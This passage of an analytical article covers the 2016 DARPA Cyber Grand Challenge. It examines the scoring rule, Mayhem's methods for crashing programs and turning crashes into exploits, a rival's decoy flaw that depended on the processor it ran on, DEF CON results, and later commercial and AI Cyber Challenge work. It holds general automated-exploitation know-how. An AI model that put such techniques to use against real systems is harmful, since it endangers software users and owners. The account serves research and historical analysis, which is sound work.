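Mayhem also benefited because the rule gave exploited programs half marks. Over the whole match, rivals exploited its programs 160 times and Xandra's 61 times. If exploited programs had earned nothing for the round, Mayhem would have lost about 9,900 more points than Xandra, which is more than its winning margin. This estimate leaves out attack bonuses, and teams would probably have patched more under a harsher rule, so it doesn't show who would have won.

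### Would a machine that did nothing have come third?

The baseline's 258,500 points would have beaten Mechanical Phish, the third-placed machine, by 4,048. Team Shellphish made its own estimate on the stricter assumption that a program, once exploited, stayed exploited, and got 255,678, which was still enough for third place.

fuzyll gave two caveats. He had not been able to audit all of the scores and trusted the organisers' figures, although DARPA did run its own verification overnight before confirming the winner. Some attacks may also have failed only because every rival had already patched the program, in which case they would have worked on an idle machine without showing up in his count. Team Shellphish doubted that attackers had held back many exploits for this reason, since Mayhem had patched only 10 programs and so was usually an open target.

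fuzyll's estimate includes 259 cases of a program being exploited in a round. If it left out just 41 more, the idle machine would fall below Mechanical Phish. Third place is therefore less certain than the broader finding that doing nothing was competitive with most of the field.

The organisers' measurements also varied. Team Shellphish found small differences in first-round availability that could have changed some of the lower places. They could not have decided the winner, because Mayhem's average was 0.9978 and Xandra's was 0.9973.

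fuzyll did not blame the design of the game. He thought the idle machine's score reflected "the difficulty of the problem space and the incompleteness of each system", and expected the problem to shrink as the machines improved. He also suspected that uncertainty about the rules had led teams to put too little effort into attack and availability. His table supports him to a degree. The theoretical maximum was 568,800 points, more than twice what Mayhem scored, so a much better machine would have left an idle one far behind.

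But the rule also guaranteed a high minimum score. An idle machine would have collected 142,200 points even if rivals had exploited every program in every round. Price and colleagues advise organisers of future contests to test a scoring rule against several imaginary teams, including one that does nothing.

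## What did the win show, according to Avgerinos and others?

Avgerinos has said little in public about what the win showed. On his University of Athens page, he calls Mayhem "the fully autonomous cybersecurity system that won the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge" and adds that it later entered the Smithsonian's museum of American history. On an older homepage, from before the final, he mentions the contest only as one of "some pretty cool projects" at his new company. He doesn't discuss the risks of AI on either page.

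"Fully autonomous" fairly describes Mayhem in the final, where DARPA would not even restart the machine, but it less accurately describes what Mayhem did afterwards.

### The 2018 paper

*The Mayhem Cyber Reasoning System* (Avgerinos, Brumley and colleagues, 2018) is the fullest technical account that carries Avgerinos's name. The paper lists its seven authors alphabetically, which is why he comes first, and it presents their joint views. *Hacking Without Humans* (张, 曹 and colleagues, 2018), a set of student slides in Chinese, summarises the paper's main results.

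According to the slides, Mayhem found inputs that crashed 67 of the 82 challenge programs. Symbolic execution and fuzzing each crashed 62, with 57 in common, so using both added only five programs to what either one reached. That gain is smaller than one might expect from Brumley's claim that a cooperating portfolio "is always going to outperform any single technique". But the count may understate the benefit, because the two techniques fed each other inputs and a count of programs leaves out any extra bugs within the same program.

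Mayhem had two ways of turning a crash into an attack. It could vary the crashing input, track how the crashed program's state changed, and infer which parts of the input controlled what. Or it could follow the crashing path with symbolic execution and use the solver to find an input that also met the referee's standard of proof. Some services sent the client a random number to repeat or a simple sum to solve, so no fixed input would work against them. For these, Mayhem built into the attack a small solver that calculated the right reply during the exchange.

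Even so, Team Shellphish counted only 10 programs that Mayhem successfully attacked. Mayhem's breakdown explains some of the gap between 67 and 10, but Mechanical Phish kept running and also crashed far more programs than it exploited.

The slides also report that Mayhem could recognise a flaw only when a test input crashed the program, so it would miss one that leaked a password while the program kept running.

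A related weakness was that Mayhem's repairs could block an attack without fixing the programmer's original mistake. Mayhem inserted checks on conditions that hold when a program behaves properly and fail during an attack, and a failed check shut the program down safely. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* concedes that, to a security expert, "harden" is probably a better word than "patch" for what Mayhem did.

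### Walker's and Brumley's readings

On the evening of the final, Walker told DARPA that the contest had provided "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible". He compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which also covered only a short distance. The match supports the claim that machine-speed defence is possible, since the machines found, exploited and repaired flaws without human help. It is weaker evidence that such defence is scalable, because a machine that did nothing would have beaten most of the field.

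Brumley concluded in 2018 that human effort alone cannot check all the software people release, and that people can teach computers to do at least some of what the best hackers do. His example of a great hacker was Loki, who broke into three web browsers at a 2016 competition and won $145,000. Mayhem's run on the Debian programs had cost $21 per exploit. The comparison overstates Mayhem's advantage, because browser makers spend heavily on defending their products and most Debian programs get far less attention. The $21 also presumably leaves out the years of research behind the tool.

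Brumley thought machines had not yet caught up with people. He credited machines with precision, brute force and scale, and people with abstraction, intuition and creativity. By creativity he meant inventing new kinds of attack, such as the timing attack, in which an intruder works out a secret from how long a program takes to answer. A machine will not find timing leaks unless someone programs it to look for them, but it could then look for them in every program in the world.

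The final had already produced a good example of what machines lacked. Rubeus had put the fake flaw that wasted several teams' attacks in 28 of the 32 services it replaced, according to 张 and colleagues. Each of these programs checked which processor it was running on and exposed the flaw only if the processor's identification differed from that of the referee's computers. A rival testing the program on its own machine found an easy target that needed just 12 bytes of input. Mayhem attacked the fake flaw repeatedly and never scored against a program that contained it. Rubeus's makers were counting on having no human opponent who might read the code and wonder what the check was for.

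The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was more worried about such systems. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that the group urged researchers to consider how easily their tools could become weapons, and pointed to biologists who had suspended work on dangerous organisms. Morris took some comfort that programs like Mayhem did not learn as they operated. That is not much reassurance, because a criminal could still use a tool that writes working exploits.

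### Last place against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the DEF CON capture-the-flag tournament against 14 human teams. Walker told DARPA beforehand that any result except last place "would be shocking".

Mayhem came last in the tournament with 72,047 points, according to the official results from the organisers, LegitBS (2016). The team above it scored 73,368, and the winner, Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), scored 113,555. PPP was Carnegie Mellon's own team and had people in common with Mayhem's. Brumley was PPP's faculty mentor, Nighswander was its captain and Williamson was a member.

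LegitBS congratulated Mayhem and noted that it had pulled ahead of human teams many times. Brumley wrote that it was beating some of them on two of the three days. In Vamosi's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a ForAllSecure podcast, Rebert said more modestly that "we were not last all the time." The podcast's host gives PPP's score as 133,000 points and cites a gap of 300 points above Mayhem, but neither figure matches the official table, which LegitBS issued after rerunning the match to correct its own scoring error.

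The official gap of 1,321 points, under 2% of Mayhem's score, may make the match look closer than it was. The tournament used the Cyber Grand Challenge's platform, and if its scoring was similar, a team could earn a large share of the points just by keeping its services running.

Mayhem's makers offered two explanations for the result. Nighswander said that the Cyber Grand Challenge had about 100 programs, mostly of easy or medium difficulty, while DEF CON had a dozen or fewer, all very hard. A machine that is good at covering many programs quickly has little advantage when there are only a few hard ones.

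The other explanation was technical. DARPA had been so anxious about leaks that LegitBS had to build its own version of the contest server, and nobody had a real chance to test Mayhem on it. The new server's traffic records reversed the sender and receiver, so an attack by PPP on Mayhem appeared as an attack by Mayhem on PPP. The human players noticed and swapped them back, but Mayhem could not interpret the data, so it could not learn from its rivals' attacks. Rebert spent much of one night fixing this, after which Mayhem found a few more crashes.

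The difficulty of the programs is the more convincing explanation. It fits Walker's forecast, which he made before anyone knew about the traffic records. The reversed records surely did some damage, but a few extra crashes don't suggest that the reversal decided the result, and the only accounts of it come from Mayhem's own team. Williamson said he still did not know how Mayhem would have done on equal terms. The repair also meant that Mayhem now had help, which the rules of this tournament allowed.

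Mayhem did impress the winners at least once. PPP had found a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte where it did not belong. The players could crash the program with it but doubted they could do much more. Mayhem used the byte to change part of a stored address, which made the program restore the wrong variables and allowed a further attack. Another PPP member, Eyre, remembered that a teammate was struggling to exploit what may have been the same bug when Mayhem used it against them.

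PPP also copied some of Mayhem's patches because it thought they were good and its members had inside knowledge that the patches would not contain a hidden back door. Other teams copied Mayhem's patches without that knowledge.

A team that combined people and a machine did only a little better than Mayhem. Vamosi mentions that this team brought its own contest machine and came tenth. The tenth-placed team in the official table is Shellphish, with 78,044 points. Rebert pointed out that it is hard to tell whether the people or the system deserve the credit for a hybrid team's result.

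### From the contest to real software

DARPA had made the contest's programs unusually easy to analyse. Programs use system calls to ask the operating system to do things such as send data or reserve memory, and a symbolic executor needs a model of each call. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, DECREE, the contest's operating system, had seven system calls, while Linux has more than 300. They compared the contest to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert, and expected the 2016 machines to struggle with real software as much as those cars would have struggled in a city.

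The second-placed team, GrammaTech, had a similar experience. Bierman (2024), in *Proteus*, describes how the team turned its contest technology into a product, which involved combining more than ten separate tools and moving them out of a "simple, controlled, and academic environment".

The bug-finding half of Mayhem did work on software outside the contest. In his account for ForAllSecure, Williamson describes using it to test objdump, a standard tool for inspecting compiled programs. He chose objdump because other people had already fuzzed its main library heavily and new bug reports had become rare, so any bug Mayhem found would probably be one that other tools had missed. In about 60 hours on one ordinary workstation, Mayhem found 12 bugs that received public vulnerability numbers. Three corrupted memory and might have let an attacker run code, eight could reveal the contents of memory,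 and one could only crash the program.

This is better evidence than the contest that Mayhem could find new flaws in real software, although Williamson chose the target himself and reported no working exploits. The work was also far from autonomous. Each morning he sorted through the crashes and reported the bugs. The library's maintainer then wrote the fixes, some of which removed a whole pattern of similar mistakes, and Williamson applied them and restarted Mayhem.

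ForAllSecure did not sell Mayhem's automatic repair, at least at first. In 2021, when Avgerinos was the company's vice president of engineering, Mastilak wrote on its blog that automatic patching had "yet to be done in the real world" and that the product might not be doing it. So five years after Mayhem won a contest meant to speed up repair, its customers mainly used it to find bugs for people to fix.

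### Team Atlanta's criticism

In 2024, while competing in DARPA's next contest, Team Atlanta, a group of universities and Samsung laboratories, argued that the scoring rule had shaped the 2016 outcome. It said machines tended to do better if they put availability ahead of fixing bugs, because exploiting a flaw was much harder than patching it. Many of its members had worked on Crspy, which finished last in 2016, so they knew the contest well but also had a reason to blame the rules.

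Mayhem's result fits the criticism well. In Davidson's ranking of the seven machines, it came first for availability and sixth for security. The other six machines fit less well. They finished in the order of their security ranks, except that the bottom two changed places, and Jima came sixth overall despite having the third-best availability.

The criticism is still right about incentives, because patching lost most of the machines more points than it saved.

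### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest competition so far for fully autonomous cyber reasoning systems. The new systems used large language models and worked on real open-source software. By DARPA's count, the finalists found 54 planted flaws, patched 43 of them and discovered 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

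The 54 flaws are not directly comparable to the 20 programs that machines exploited in 2016. An attack in 2016 had to take control of a rival's program or steal secret data from it. In the new contest, Team Atlanta explains, a system proved a flaw by supplying an input that triggered it, much as in the 2015 qualifier. The closest figure from the 2016 final is therefore the 67 programs that Mayhem crashed, although that figure counts programs rather than flaws.

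The 2016 machines worked on small programs with only the compiled code, while the new systems could read the source code of projects that could be enormous. Team Atlanta put the Linux kernel, a semifinal target, at 20 million lines. The organisers also supplied harnesses, short programs that feed input to a chosen part of the software, which could make a flaw much easier or harder to reach.

General protections like those the 2016 machines used were no longer enough in the new contest. The rules required a patch to remove the particular flaw and keep the software working correctly, and the organisers checked this with tests that the teams could not see. One of Team Atlanta's semifinal patches stopped the crash and passed all the public tests but failed a hidden one. The 43 patches are therefore more impressive than they look beside the qualifier, where the teams together fixed all 590 known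 flaws.

The older techniques were still useful. Before the 2024 semifinal, Team Atlanta shifted its effort towards fuzzing. The team had expected language models to find most of the bugs by reading the code, but the rules required an input that reached each bug, and producing one is harder than spotting a suspicious line.

DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), an episode of the agency's podcast, lists Nighswander as a member of a rival team, Theori. In *Thesis Requirements*, his guide for students, Avgerinos writes that he is "extremely interested" in combining symbolic tools with language models, and suggests building systems that use both to write exploits and patches. One student whose thesis he supervised finished a project on patching with language models in October 2025.

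Bugcrowd, a security-testing company, bought ForAllSecure in 2025, according to Avgerinos. Bugcrowd's product sheet, *Mayhem Code Security* (2025), describes Mayhem as "automated offensive testing" for companies whose staff cannot manually review computer-generated code fast enough. Bugcrowd promises that it will find twice as many bugs as fuzzing alone. The 2018 figures, in which symbolic execution added five programs to fuzzing's 62, suggest a much smaller gain, though one program can contain many bugs.
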